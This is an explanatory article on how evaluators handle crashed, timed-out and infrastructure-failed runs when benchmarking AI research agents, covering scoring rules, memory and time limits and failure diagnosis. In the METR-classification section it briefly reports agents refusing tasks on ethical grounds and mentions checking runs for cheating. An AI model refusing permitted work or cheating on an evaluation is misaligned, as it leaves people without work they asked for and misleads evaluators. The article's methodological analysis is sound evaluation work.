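# Handling crashed, timed-out and infrastructure-failed runs in evaluations of AI research agents

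## What counts as a failed run, and why it changes the result

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly read files, write and run code, and look at the output without human help. Evaluators test such agents on machine learning research tasks, such as training a classifier on an unfamiliar dataset or turning a raw language model into one that answers questions well. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from its start until it is scored or stops. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, and its headline number is usually some average over many runs.

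Some runs stop for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. The service that hosts the model stops responding, a machine goes down, or the program that checks the answer never starts. The evaluator is left with a run that has no score or a meaningless one, and must decide whether to exclude it, count it as zero, grade whatever the agent had produced by then, or run the attempt again. Published evaluations handle these runs differently, and the choice can change an agent's score by more than the gap between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

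### The parts of a run

MLE-bench makes a good specimen. It is a set of 75 tasks taken from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, assembled each task from a description of the competition, a dataset and grading code. A run goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the software that manages the run, starts a container: an isolated computing environment with the dataset and some useful packages inside.
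2. The harness sends the instructions to the model, usually over the network to a company's servers (the API).
3. The model replies with code or a command. The harness executes it in the container and sends the output back to the model. This loop can go on for 24 hours.
4. When the agent finishes or time runs out, the grader looks for a file of predictions at a fixed location and scores it against answers the agent never saw.
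5. If the score would have earned a medal in the original Kaggle competition, the run counts as a success.

So there are five parts: model, harness, container, task and grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, splits the harness in two, with one piece that turns the model into an agent and another that launches runs, records them and adds up the scores. A fault in either piece can spoil a run, so one word is enough for both. (The guide also calls a run a "trial", as many papers do.)

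Any of these parts can break. Chan and colleagues tried to evaluate Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the API kept blocking calls because a filter had flagged the model's outputs as recitation, and their results table has no row for it. The same team saw agents issue commands that overloaded the container's memory or disk space, after which the system killed the process and the run ended early. Tasks can also break, sometimes after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, and found that 28 needed repair. In 12 of those, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page.

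Grader failures are worse because they look like ordinary results. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, uses the term "false zero" for a score of 0 recorded when the grader never ran. Some of its graders needed a testing tool called pytest, which certain reference solutions happened to install. The benchmark's own check of those tasks therefore passed, but an agent, which never runs the reference solution, got a zero because the pytest command did not exist. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) adds that when grading does not happen, evaluation software usually stores the missing grade as a failure.

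An infrastructure failure is a run stopped or spoiled by the API, network, container, hardware or harness around the agent, while an agent-caused failure is a run that broke because of something the agent did. The overloaded memory in MLE-bench was agent-caused, since every agent's instructions specified its hardware.

It is not always clear whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the agent chose a sound modelling approach, launched training in the background, scheduled a wake-up call and ended its turn. The agent had been told that the harness would call it again, but the call never came. The container shut down while training was still running, and the agent submitted no predictions. The status file recorded a success because the container process had exited cleanly. The paper labels the root cause "robustness",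 which faults the agent for relying on the wake-up call without checking that it would work. I don't think that label is wrong, but an evaluator could reasonably blame the harness.

### Why research tasks are so exposed

A multiple-choice test has few of these problems because a model answers each question in seconds and repeating it costs almost nothing. Research tasks take hours on expensive machines, so evaluators can afford few repeats.

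OpenAI, which built MLE-bench, recommends giving the agent 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one A10 graphics processor (GPU). It also recommends running all 75 competitions with at least three seeds, meaning three full passes through the benchmark, or 225 runs. Chan and colleagues put one pass at 1,800 GPU-hours. Their best agent also used 127.5 million input tokens and produced 15 million output tokens per pass (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

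Longer runs are more likely to fail because there is more time for a fault to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has a 0.5% chance of a fatal fault in each hour. A one-hour run then has a 99.5% chance of finishing, while a 24-hour run has a chance of 0.995^24, or about 88.7%. An evaluator who launches 225 of these 24-hour runs should expect to lose around 25.

Real faults tend to be spread unevenly across runs. Anthropic's guide warns that leftover files, exhausted resources or a shared memory limit can make many runs fail together, so those runs are not independent measurements. An outage at the model's provider could also make every run in progress fail.

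Other research benchmarks require similar resources. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to improve a language model, and computes its overall score across four base models and seven target tests. *Scientist World* (2026) allows 30 GPU-hours per run, equivalent to one GPU running for 30 hours. *ResearchGym* (2026) estimates that a single pass through its AI research problems costs about $300 in API charges plus $360 for GPU time.

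Longer projects have even more work to lose when they are interrupted, but they need not lose all of it. *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents carry out research on training language models, reports a campaign that ran for 104 hours and cost about $11,800. Outages of 11 to 69 minutes interrupted the campaign, but the agents' sessions resumed from saved records, and 23 of 3,086 GPU-hours of work were lost. If an evaluation's harness cannot resume a run, an interruption destroys everything the agent had done up to that point.

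When an evaluation has few repeats, each failed run can change the average a lot. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) tested agents three times per task and reported the number of valid runs beside each average. On an image-classification task, one 14-billion-parameter model has a mean accuracy of 0.243 with one valid run out of three. The mean and standard deviation are consistent only with the valid run scoring about 0.73 and the two invalid runs being counted as zeros. Averaging only valid runs would have given 0.73. The table doesn't list the reasons for the invalid runs, and the model may well have caused them, but counting them as zeros lowers the average by the same amount either way.

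Evaluators seldom publish how often their runs fail, but METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes the problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete at a given success rate. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. These should in theory finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Restarts account for only part of the delay, because that time also covers setting up the model and having people check runs for cheating.

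In a study of how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues dropped roughly 27% of runs as infrastructure failures. They kept only the runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or the agent running out of time. The rest included provider interruptions, login errors, container crashes and timeouts during setup. Agents may have caused some of the crashes, so I'd read 27% as the share of runs without a clean ending and not as a measured rate of machine faults. That is still a large share, and most Terminal-Bench tasks are far shorter than a day.

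### The four choices

A failure-handling rule states what happens to a failed run. It can send the run to one of four places.

- **Exclude it.** The run disappears from the successes and also from the denominator, the number of runs by which the evaluator divides. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, does this with infrastructure failures. Failures that belong to the model, such as calling a tool that does not exist, stay in.
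- **Score it as zero.** The run stays in the denominator and adds nothing to the total. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common language for describing benchmarks, stores an execution error separately from a wrong answer but counts both as zero in the average. OpenAI's leaderboard for MLE-bench does something close to this for several entries: where a seed is incomplete, failing scores fill the gaps.
- **Score the partial result.** The grader works on whatever the agent left behind. Terminal-Bench treats runs that hit the time limit this way, and 11.8% of the ones graded pass. In a machine learning task the remains might be a half-trained model or a prediction file from an earlier attempt.
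- **Rerun it.** A fresh attempt replaces the failed one. *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that run in parallel, repeats runs lost to documented infrastructure faults with the same task, model and settings. It accepts exactly one valid score per planned run and never picks the best of several.

Evaluators often combine these rules. *Scientist World* retries a run up to three times after a temporary infrastructure fault, then records a failure, so it applies a rerun rule first and a zero rule once the retries run out. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reruns or flags runs with such faults and never counts them against the model. If the faults keep recurring for one combination of settings, it reports that combination as not comparable. Sometimes the evaluation code applies a rule that nobody deliberately chose. *Rollout Cards* (2026), an audit of 50 public code repositories, looked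 for code that turns an error into a score of 0.0 or averages over only the surviving runs.

Counting stopped runs as failures can change an agent's score by several percentage points. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 scientific programs. This is performance engineering on ordinary processors, not machine learning research, but the runs are long (eight hours each) and every agent gets one scored run per task. The benchmark replaces runs stopped by an infrastructure or API failure, and scores runs that the agent itself broke. The provider's safety system stopped three runs by Claude Opus 5.5 after flagging cybersecurity or biology content. *Accelerate Bench* counted all three as failures, which gave the agent a score of 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks it scored 65.6%.

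The leading agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 67.4% on all 32 tasks. Its lead is 8 points if the other agent's three failed runs count as zeros and under 2 points if they are excluded, although the second comparison sets 29 tasks against 32, so the scores are not fully comparable. Both treatments have some merit, because someone who wanted those three programs made faster would have got nothing from the agent, but the zeros don't measure how well it optimises code. Liu and colleagues report both figures, which seems right to me.

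### Sixty runs, two scores

A hypothetical evaluator plans 60 runs of one agent. Of these, 24 succeed, 27 finish but fail the task, and 9 crash. The crash rate is 15%, well below the share that Buchanan and colleagues filtered out.

Excluding the crashes gives a success rate of 24/51 = 47.1%, while scoring them as zero gives 24/60 = 40.0%.

The two rules give success rates 7.1 percentage points apart for the same work by the agent. The standard error of a 40% success rate over 60 independent runs, the usual measure of how much the rate varies by chance, is about 6.3 points. More runs would reduce the standard error but not the gap between the rules. With 600 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 2 points and the gap would still be 7.1.

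The gap can also change which agent ranks higher. A second agent with 26 successes in 60 runs and no crashes would score 43.3% under either rule. It would rank above the first agent if crashes count as zero, but below it if crashed runs are excluded.

The right figure depends on what happened in the nine runs, and it may be neither 47.1% nor 40.0%. Excluding them means assuming that they would have succeeded about as often as the other 51, while scoring them as zero means assuming that none would have succeeded or that a crash should count as a failure. Scoring them as zero understates the agent's performance if a network outage hit them at random, but excluding them overstates it if the agent tried each time to load a dataset too large for the machine's memory. One of the nine might also have saved a good model before it crashed, or several might finish normally if rerun.

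## Setting time, memory and compute limits before the runs

Containers need memory limits and runs need time limits, because otherwise one agent could take over a shared machine or work indefinitely. Evaluators cause some failures themselves by setting these limits too tight, which stops runs that would have finished on a slightly larger machine. Very loose limits let an agent succeed with methods that a normal allowance would rule out.

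### Soft and hard memory limits

The software that runs containers accepts two separate memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves for a container up front. This is a soft limit, which a container can exceed for a while if the machine has memory to spare. The kill threshold is a hard limit, and the software terminates a container that reaches it.

Suppose a task's container is guaranteed 8 GB of memory and the agent's program needs 6 GB for nearly all of the run. While converting a dataset to another format, the program holds two copies of it and needs 9 GB for a few seconds. If the kill threshold is also 8 GB, the run is killed at that point. If the threshold is 24 GB, the container can use the extra 1 GB and the run continues.

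A container that needs more processor time than its limit allows usually slows down instead of crashing, so a tight limit on cores tends to cause a timeout hours later.

Programs can also exceed a memory limit because they detect more resources than the task is allowed to use. Buchanan and colleagues describe repairs that Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, made to Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, parallel software builds used up the memory until Z.ai capped the number of processor cores visible to the container. The mismatch can be large on shared servers. The machines that Liu and colleagues used for *Accelerate Bench* have 96 cores and about 2 TB of memory, while each task gets four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GiB.

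### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the best available test of how much these settings matter. Anthropic's staff began the test after they ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, and their scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

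The cause was that Anthropic's cluster enforced resource limits more strictly than the leaderboard's provider. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of CPU and memory for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

Staff then ran the whole benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

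| Allowance | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (strict) | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | no significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell between 1x and 3x, and the probability of a difference at least that large if the setting had no effect (the p-value) was less than 0.001. The change in success rate over the same range was small enough to be explained by chance.

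Above 3x, however, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6. Runs that no longer hit errors could account for at most 1.6 points of that gain, even if all of them had passed. The rest must have come from runs that would have finished anyway but now produced a correct answer, because the agent could install large packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory.

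In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on one another), some models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. This works under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library and stay well below the limit. The memory limit therefore determines whether the first approach can succeed.

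Anthropic found the same direction of effect on its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran an experiment on SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software, using 227 problems with 10 attempts each. The success rate again rose steadily with memory, but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. Anthropic expected a smaller effect there because the tasks need fewer resources.

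### The killed runs were not a random sample

Anthropic reports that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. In these runs, the agent hit the memory limit while exploring and was not on the way to a correct solution. This would make sense if agents on the wrong track are more likely to run unnecessary, resource-heavy operations.

The headline scores alone don't establish this. Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points. If the rescued runs had passed at an ordinary rate of, say, 60%, the overall score would have risen by about 2.2 points. Anthropic puts the observed spread across the moderate settings at just under 2 points, which is too close to that figure to show whether the rescued runs passed at an ordinary rate. Anthropic's statement that it saw the pattern in its data is better support, although it published no count.

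If the finding is right, excluding the killed runs would overstate the agent's pass rate. In a set of 1,000 runs at 1x where 58 are killed and 550 pass, excluding the killed runs gives 550/942 = 58.4%, while counting them as failures gives 55.0%. If six of the 58 would have passed with more memory, the true pass rate is 55.6%, much closer to the 55.0% figure.

How to treat a run killed for exceeding its memory limit also depends on whether the agent or the limit was at fault. Anthropic counted these kills as infrastructure errors, whereas Liu and colleagues keep runs in which the agent caused the container to run out of memory and score whatever it submitted. Both choices are defensible, but the second is fair only if the limit leaves room for a brief spike. Otherwise the agent can lose a run because of a few seconds of high memory use that it could hardly have predicted.

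### Choosing the headroom

Anthropic recommends setting both a memory floor and a memory ceiling for each task. The gap between them should be large enough to absorb spikes in memory use, but small enough that scores at the floor and the ceiling differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores stayed within noise with a ceiling of three times the recommended amount. The multiplier will differ on other benchmarks, so evaluators should report the one they use.

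This method is less reliable on small benchmarks. With three runs per task, almost any two settings will give scores within noise of each other, so a memory limit will pass the test even if it changes what the benchmark measures. An evaluator with few runs would do better to record peak memory in some trial runs and check which approaches exceed the limit.

Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, raising any limit that was too tight to at least 1.5 times the measured needs of the reference solution and the grading code. (Anthropic's 3x multiplies the task's recommended amount, regardless of what the solution uses, so the two multipliers aren't directly comparable.) The rule guarantees that one known solution fits, but an agent may have a valid approach that needs more. According to the version 2.1 notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026), eight of the 89 tasks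 had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

For three of the repaired tasks, only the resources changed. With more memory, the average pass rate across agents rose from 15.0% to 18.3% on one and from 8.3% to 10.0% on another, but both increases could easily be due to chance. The third, a password-cracking task, got more time as well as more memory, and its average pass rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%.

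### What carries over to GPU work

Anthropic's experiments used coding tasks and did not vary the type, number or memory of GPUs. The findings about ordinary memory should still apply to research agents, because they also load datasets, install packages and run several processes at once in containers with the same two settings. The effect was larger on Terminal-Bench than on the lighter SWE-bench tasks, which suggests, by extrapolation, that heavy research tasks could be even more sensitive.

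Running out of GPU memory is different because the container normally keeps running. The program that asked for more memory than the card has gets an error message, so the agent can read it and try something smaller. *PostTrainBench* tells agents that if the evaluation script fails, GPU memory is the likely cause and they should reduce the number of simultaneous requests. Handling these errors is therefore usually part of the agent's job. The exception is when several runs share a card, because one run can then fail due to another's memory use.

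The bn-fit-modify problem probably has a GPU equivalent. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.3 Codex nearly always used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs much less memory than training the whole model. Gemini 3.1 Pro trained the whole model in about 66% of cases. A GPU with less memory would presumably hurt Gemini more, but *PostTrainBench* ran every agent on the same kind of GPU, so the size of that effect is unknown.

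### Task time limits and infrastructure timeouts

A log entry that reads "timeout" can mean either that the agent reached the task time limit or that an infrastructure timeout occurred. The task time limit is part of the test, and an agent that reaches it has had its full allowance without finishing. In an infrastructure timeout, the agent does not get its full allowance because some component took too long, for example the API to answer or the container to start. Only the first kind of timeout is evidence about what the agent can do in the time allowed.

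Many harnesses have a third time limit, which applies to each command the agent runs. The example in *setting limits*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, gives a run 15 minutes and each command 3 minutes, so that one command cannot use up the whole run. These figures are only illustrations, and 3 minutes would be too short for training a model. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) gives agents an hour on a machine with one GPU and lets a single command run for up to two thirds of that time.

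A command timeout can be the agent's fault. *PostTrainBench* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a small language model at programming. The agent started a training job on about 203,000 examples, and the command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes with the job 38% complete. The job needed an estimated nine more hours and the run had only about four left, so the agent had planned badly and the job would not have finished even without the command limit. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained successfully, and the final model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from zero. If the original job had needed only one more hour, the same error message would have pointed to a badly chosen command limit.

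### What the clock counts

The simplest budget is wall-clock time, the time between the start and end of the run. It is easy to enforce, but it counts every delay against the agent. An active-time budget stops the clock while the agent is waiting for something outside its control. A token budget limits how much text the model reads and writes, regardless of time.

Under a wall-clock limit, waiting can reduce an agent's work by more than the lost minutes suggest, because experiments come in whole units. Suppose an agent has eight hours, and each experiment takes 10 minutes of planning and 110 minutes of training. In one version of the run, the agent spends a total of 90 minutes waiting for the API. In another, every training job queues for 20 minutes before it gets a GPU.

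| Delay | Minutes available | Minutes per experiment | Experiments finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 120 | 4 |
| API waiting | 390 | 120 | 3 |
| GPU queue | 480 | 140 | 3 |
| Both | 390 | 140 | 2 |

Waiting for the API uses 19% of the budget but reduces the number of experiments by 25%, and the two delays together halve the number of experiments. The final score would not show this loss. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because API speed varies with traffic, though it has not formally measured the effect. It suggests spreading runs across several days and times of day.

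Inspect can limit both total clock time and working time. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* defines working time as total clock time minus the time spent on failed model calls, such as those a provider rejects for exceeding its rate limit, and the time spent waiting for shared resources such as containers. For a few model providers, Inspect cannot detect retries inside the provider's own software, so they still count as working time. As a result, two agents with the same working limit can lose different amounts of it to the same sort of outage.

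Two versions of PaperBench treat retry time differently. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours each. According to Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, an unfinished version of the benchmark for Inspect, the original code excludes retry time from the limit, while the new version uses Inspect's ordinary time limit. An agent that spends 90 minutes on retries therefore still gets 12 hours of work in the original but only 10.5 in the new version. If a provider's rate limits are severe enough, changing how retries are counted does not help. Starace and colleagues also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not complete the runs because of rate limits.

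The fair amount of time to subtract for an API outage is the time during which the agent needed the API and could not get it. Subtracting the whole outage would overcorrect, because research agents spend most of their time waiting for their own jobs. In the *Athanor* campaign, agents spent about 9% of roughly 416 agent-hours reasoning or running tools and 87% waiting for their jobs. If the API fails for half an hour in the middle of a two-hour training job, the agent may lose nothing, and subtracting the half hour would then give it extra working time and extra GPU time.

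To adjust an agent's time limit for queueing, a harness has to record when each job was submitted and when it started. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that took about ten weeks, of which roughly 90% was either queueing or training. That combined figure can't be used for the adjustment, because the agent chose to train, while the queueing may be the cluster's fault. Evaluators also shouldn't give back queueing time that the agent caused itself, for example by submitting ten jobs to one GPU.

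### Token budgets and speed

Token budgets avoid most of these problems because a model that is waiting uses no tokens, but they can run out sooner than expected. The postdoc-level science benchmark allows 200 messages and one million tokens, counting both input and output over all calls. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each call. If every exchange adds 2,000 tokens, the first call uses 2,000, the second 4,000 and so on, and the total after n calls is 1,000 × n × (n + 1). The total reaches 992,000 after 31 calls, whereas the message limit would have allowed about 100.

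Models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its full set of runs and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. An equal token budget would have cut off much more of Sonnet's work. On research tasks, a token budget also doesn't limit the most expensive resource, GPU time, since an agent could use a few thousand tokens to launch a job that trains for a week. These tasks also need a limit on GPU-hours, such as the 30 per run in *Scientist World*.

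A wall-clock time limit favors faster agents. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share was 68% for agents using the Claude Code harness and 18% for those using Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness that works with any model. Extending the limits to as much as 32 times the original closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

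So most of what looked like a difference in ability was a difference in speed. Speed is worth measuring if users will be waiting for the answer. It matters less for whether an agent can do a piece of research at all, and an evaluator who wants to know that should set a limit that agents rarely reach. Terminal-Bench moved in this direction with version 4.0, which gives every task the same eight-hour limit. Its developers chose that limit by running the tasks with ample headroom, and frontier models now seldom or never time out.

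### How long is long enough

Evaluators can look for the point at which more time stops helping. *PostTrainBench* tested several limits. After one hour, agents averaged about 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. *PostTrainBench* also tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

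These curves also show which agents an outage would hurt. Losing 90 minutes of a ten-hour run should barely affect an agent whose score levels off at five hours, but it would probably lower the score of one that is still improving. An outage can therefore change the ranking even if every run loses the same amount of time.

When an agent can make several attempts within a fixed total time, longer attempts are not always the best use of that time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 on 29 machine learning tasks. The average attempt improved steadily as its time limit grew. But when the attempts shared a total of six hours and only the best one counted, raising the limit beyond three hours per attempt brought almost no further gain. Agents allowed 12 hours used far less on average.

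The point at which scores level off depends on the model and harness. When Starace and colleagues gave the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%, with most of the progress in the first hour. A limit that was generous for o1 could be too short for a newer agent that keeps making progress for longer, so evaluators need to check again where scores level off when the models change.

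Time limits in current benchmarks range from four minutes to half a day, and benchmarks also differ in what happens at the deadline. *TML-Bench* (2026) uses small prediction tasks on tables of data and compares short time budgets, because producing a quick first model and improving it over time are different skills. *InfraDev* (2026) has agents write code for AI infrastructure and grades it on real GPUs.

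| Benchmark | Limit on the agent | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues (PaperBench) | 12 hours, one A10 GPU | The submission goes to a fresh machine, where its code gets up to 12 more hours |
| *PostTrainBench* | 10 hours, one H100 GPU | The grader tests the model saved in a fixed folder |
| *InfraDev* | 2.5 hours | A missing or empty submission scores zero; harness faults are excluded |
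| *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* | 1 hour, one T4 GPU | The grader scores whatever submission exists |
| *TML-Bench* | 4, 10 or 20 minutes | The run counts as a timeout even if a submission exists |

Most of these rules give an agent a reason to save a usable result early, while the *TML-Bench* rule makes finishing on time part of the task. Both kinds require the agent to know the rule and be able to check the time. *PostTrainBench* provides a script that prints the time remaining, and the original PaperBench code reminds agents of the time every five steps. If the harness restores time lost to an outage, it also has to correct the time it shows the agent, or the agent will plan for less time than it has.

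*PostTrainBench* also warns agents in Claude Code to make sure every process has finished before they write their last message. The agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* lost its submission because it left a background job running.

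## Finding out why a run stopped

An evaluator with nine crashed runs out of 60 has to find out what stopped each one before deciding how to handle it. Machine records can quickly show that a container ran out of memory or that an API returned errors. The transcript, the full log of the agent's messages, commands and command output, helps explain why the agent acted as it did, but it takes longer to read and two readers may disagree about it. It makes sense to check the machine records first and read transcripts only for the runs those records don't explain.

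### From the exit code to the transcript

The first things to check are the harness's status for the run and the exit code, which is a number that a program returns when it stops. Zero means that the program finished normally, but it doesn't prove that the run was sound. The AutoResearch run that ended with its training unfinished also exited with zero. On Linux, 137 usually means that something forcibly killed the program, often the system enforcing a memory limit. A harness that shuts down a container at the deadline can produce the same code.

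Container logs usually show what killed a run. Kubernetes marks a container that exceeded its own memory limit as "OOMKilled" (out of memory). It separately records an eviction, which happens when the whole machine runs short and the system removes some containers. The agent's own program normally causes an out-of-memory kill, but another run on the same machine may cause an eviction. Testkube, which makes testing software for Kubernetes, instructs its failure-sorting tool to distinguish the two and to compare a run's memory and processor use with that of earlier runs.

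Nvidia's GPU driver writes numbered errors, called Xid errors, to the system log. Xid 79 means that the machine has lost contact with the GPU, which suggests a fault in the hardware or the system around it. Xid 31 more often means that a program tried to use GPU memory it wasn't allowed to access, and the agent may well have written that program.

For every failed API call, the evaluator needs the error code, the time and the length of the wait. Code 429 means the provider refused the call because the account had exceeded its rate limit. Codes of 500 and above indicate a problem with the provider's servers. Code 400 means the request was faulty, usually because of a problem in the harness or because the conversation had exceeded the model's maximum length.

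The next check is whether failures cluster by machine or by time. Suppose the harness spread the 60 runs evenly over ten machines, and all six runs on one machine are among the nine that crashed. If crashes struck runs at random, the chance that some machine would lose all six of its runs would be about 1 in 60,000, so something about that machine almost certainly caused those six crashes. But if the harness placed every attempt at one task on the same machine, the task could be the cause instead. Sorting failures by time can similarly reveal a provider outage.

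Erratic scores can also point to a fault. METR suggests looking more closely if an agent's scores on repeated attempts at one task vary as widely as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. Something may be crashing in some runs, although lucky guesses or ambiguous instructions could produce the same pattern.

The last error message in the transcript is often a consequence of something earlier, so the reader should look for the step after which the run could no longer succeed. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that searches for this step automatically. It derives rules from the specifications of the agent's tools and the policies the agent must follow, then checks each step against them. On 115 failed runs labelled by hand, AgentRx was 23.6% better at finding the step than simply prompting a model, and 22.9% better at naming the cause. Those runs came from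 other kinds of work, such as customer service, so the gains may not carry over to ten-hour training runs.

### Sorting failures by fix or by culprit

In guidelines from 2024, METR sorted failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a little extra training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it on practically all tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff has an easy fix on the task at hand, but the fix might make the agent worse at other tasks. METR gives the example of an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

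METR counts all bugs as spurious failures and groups them by where they occur. Agent bugs are in the software around the model, such as code that cuts off part of the task description. Task bugs include missing files and graders that mark correct answers wrong. Infrastructure bugs include crashes, wrongly set time limits and a sandbox (the barrier that isolates the agent from other systems) that blocks more than intended. Spurious failures also include some model behavior, such as refusing a task on ethical grounds or submitting an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left. METR called the scheme informed guesswork and had not tested whether the categories are valid.

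Inspect sorts failures by the component that caused them. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a page of Inspect's documentation, lists standard reasons that an evaluator can store with a score. The reasons "refusal", "no_response" and "invalid_response_format" describe failures by the model under test, and these runs stay in the denominator. If a grader model returns an unreadable verdict, the reason is "grader_failed" and the run gets no score. The reason "scoring_failed" covers other faults in the scoring code. Inspect stores API errors and container failures separately, as errors. The reason field is optional, so an empty one does not mean that scoring worked.

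| Event | METR's 2024 guidelines | Inspect | Agent's doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault kills the container | Spurious (infrastructure bug) | Error | No |
| The grading model returns an unreadable verdict | Spurious (task bug) | No score | No |
| The model refuses the task | Spurious (habit) | Counts as zero | Yes |
| The model ignores a simple format instruction | Spurious (habit) | Counts as zero | Yes |
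| The model misunderstands a technical concept | Real | Counts as zero | Yes |

The two schemes classify refusals and bad habits differently, and these can far outnumber machine faults. For its report on GPT-4o, METR ran each agent ten times on each of 77 tasks and dropped under 3% of runs because of errors the agent had not caused. It then classified the main mistake in 152 of GPT-4o's failed runs, judging 78 (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 tradeoffs. Bad reasoning was the most common mistake, with 43 runs, and another 18 runs failed because the agent submitted an answer far too early.

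METR's broad category of spurious failures suits its purpose, which was to estimate what a model could do after someone improved it, for example a thief who stole and retrained it. A refusal offers little protection against that if a small amount of training would remove it. For someone choosing an agent for research work, though, a refusal is a failure like any other. Excluding every spurious failure as though the infrastructure had caused it would produce an estimate of an improved agent's performance, not a measurement of the existing agent's.

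Such estimates are also uncertain. METR took ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten then succeeded. Of the six that still failed, three did so because the agent began repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Some of the four might also have succeeded on an ordinary second attempt, so the result may overstate the effect of the fix.

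METR faced the same uncertainty when it evaluated o1-preview in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR found a high rate of potentially fixable failures even after it adapted the harness, and only a small proportion of failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. The model did worse than existing public models with a basic harness, but roughly matched the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the adapted one. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities.

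Recording both who caused each failure and how hard it would be to fix lets an evaluator answer either question later.

### When the agent and the machinery share the blame

Many failures happen only when a weakness in the infrastructure combines with a particular choice by the agent. A useful test is whether another agent in the same environment would have avoided the failure by following ordinary good practice, with the information that the first agent had or could easily have found. If so, the failure is agent-caused; otherwise, it is an infrastructure failure. Other agents' runs on the same task provide some evidence for this judgment and are a better basis for it than a reviewer's guess.

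Memory and disk failures are usually the easiest to judge. The MLE-bench agents that overloaded their machines had ample memory and about 4 TB of disk. Chan and colleagues found that agents planned poorly for resources and time in all three harnesses they tested, and rarely mentioned how long their code would take. A competent agent would have checked the size of the data and loaded it in pieces, so these crashes count as agent-caused under this test too. The agent is not at fault if another run's leftover files had nearly filled the disk before its first command, or if the kill threshold left no room for a brief spike in memory use, as in the strictest setting of Anthropic's memory experiments.

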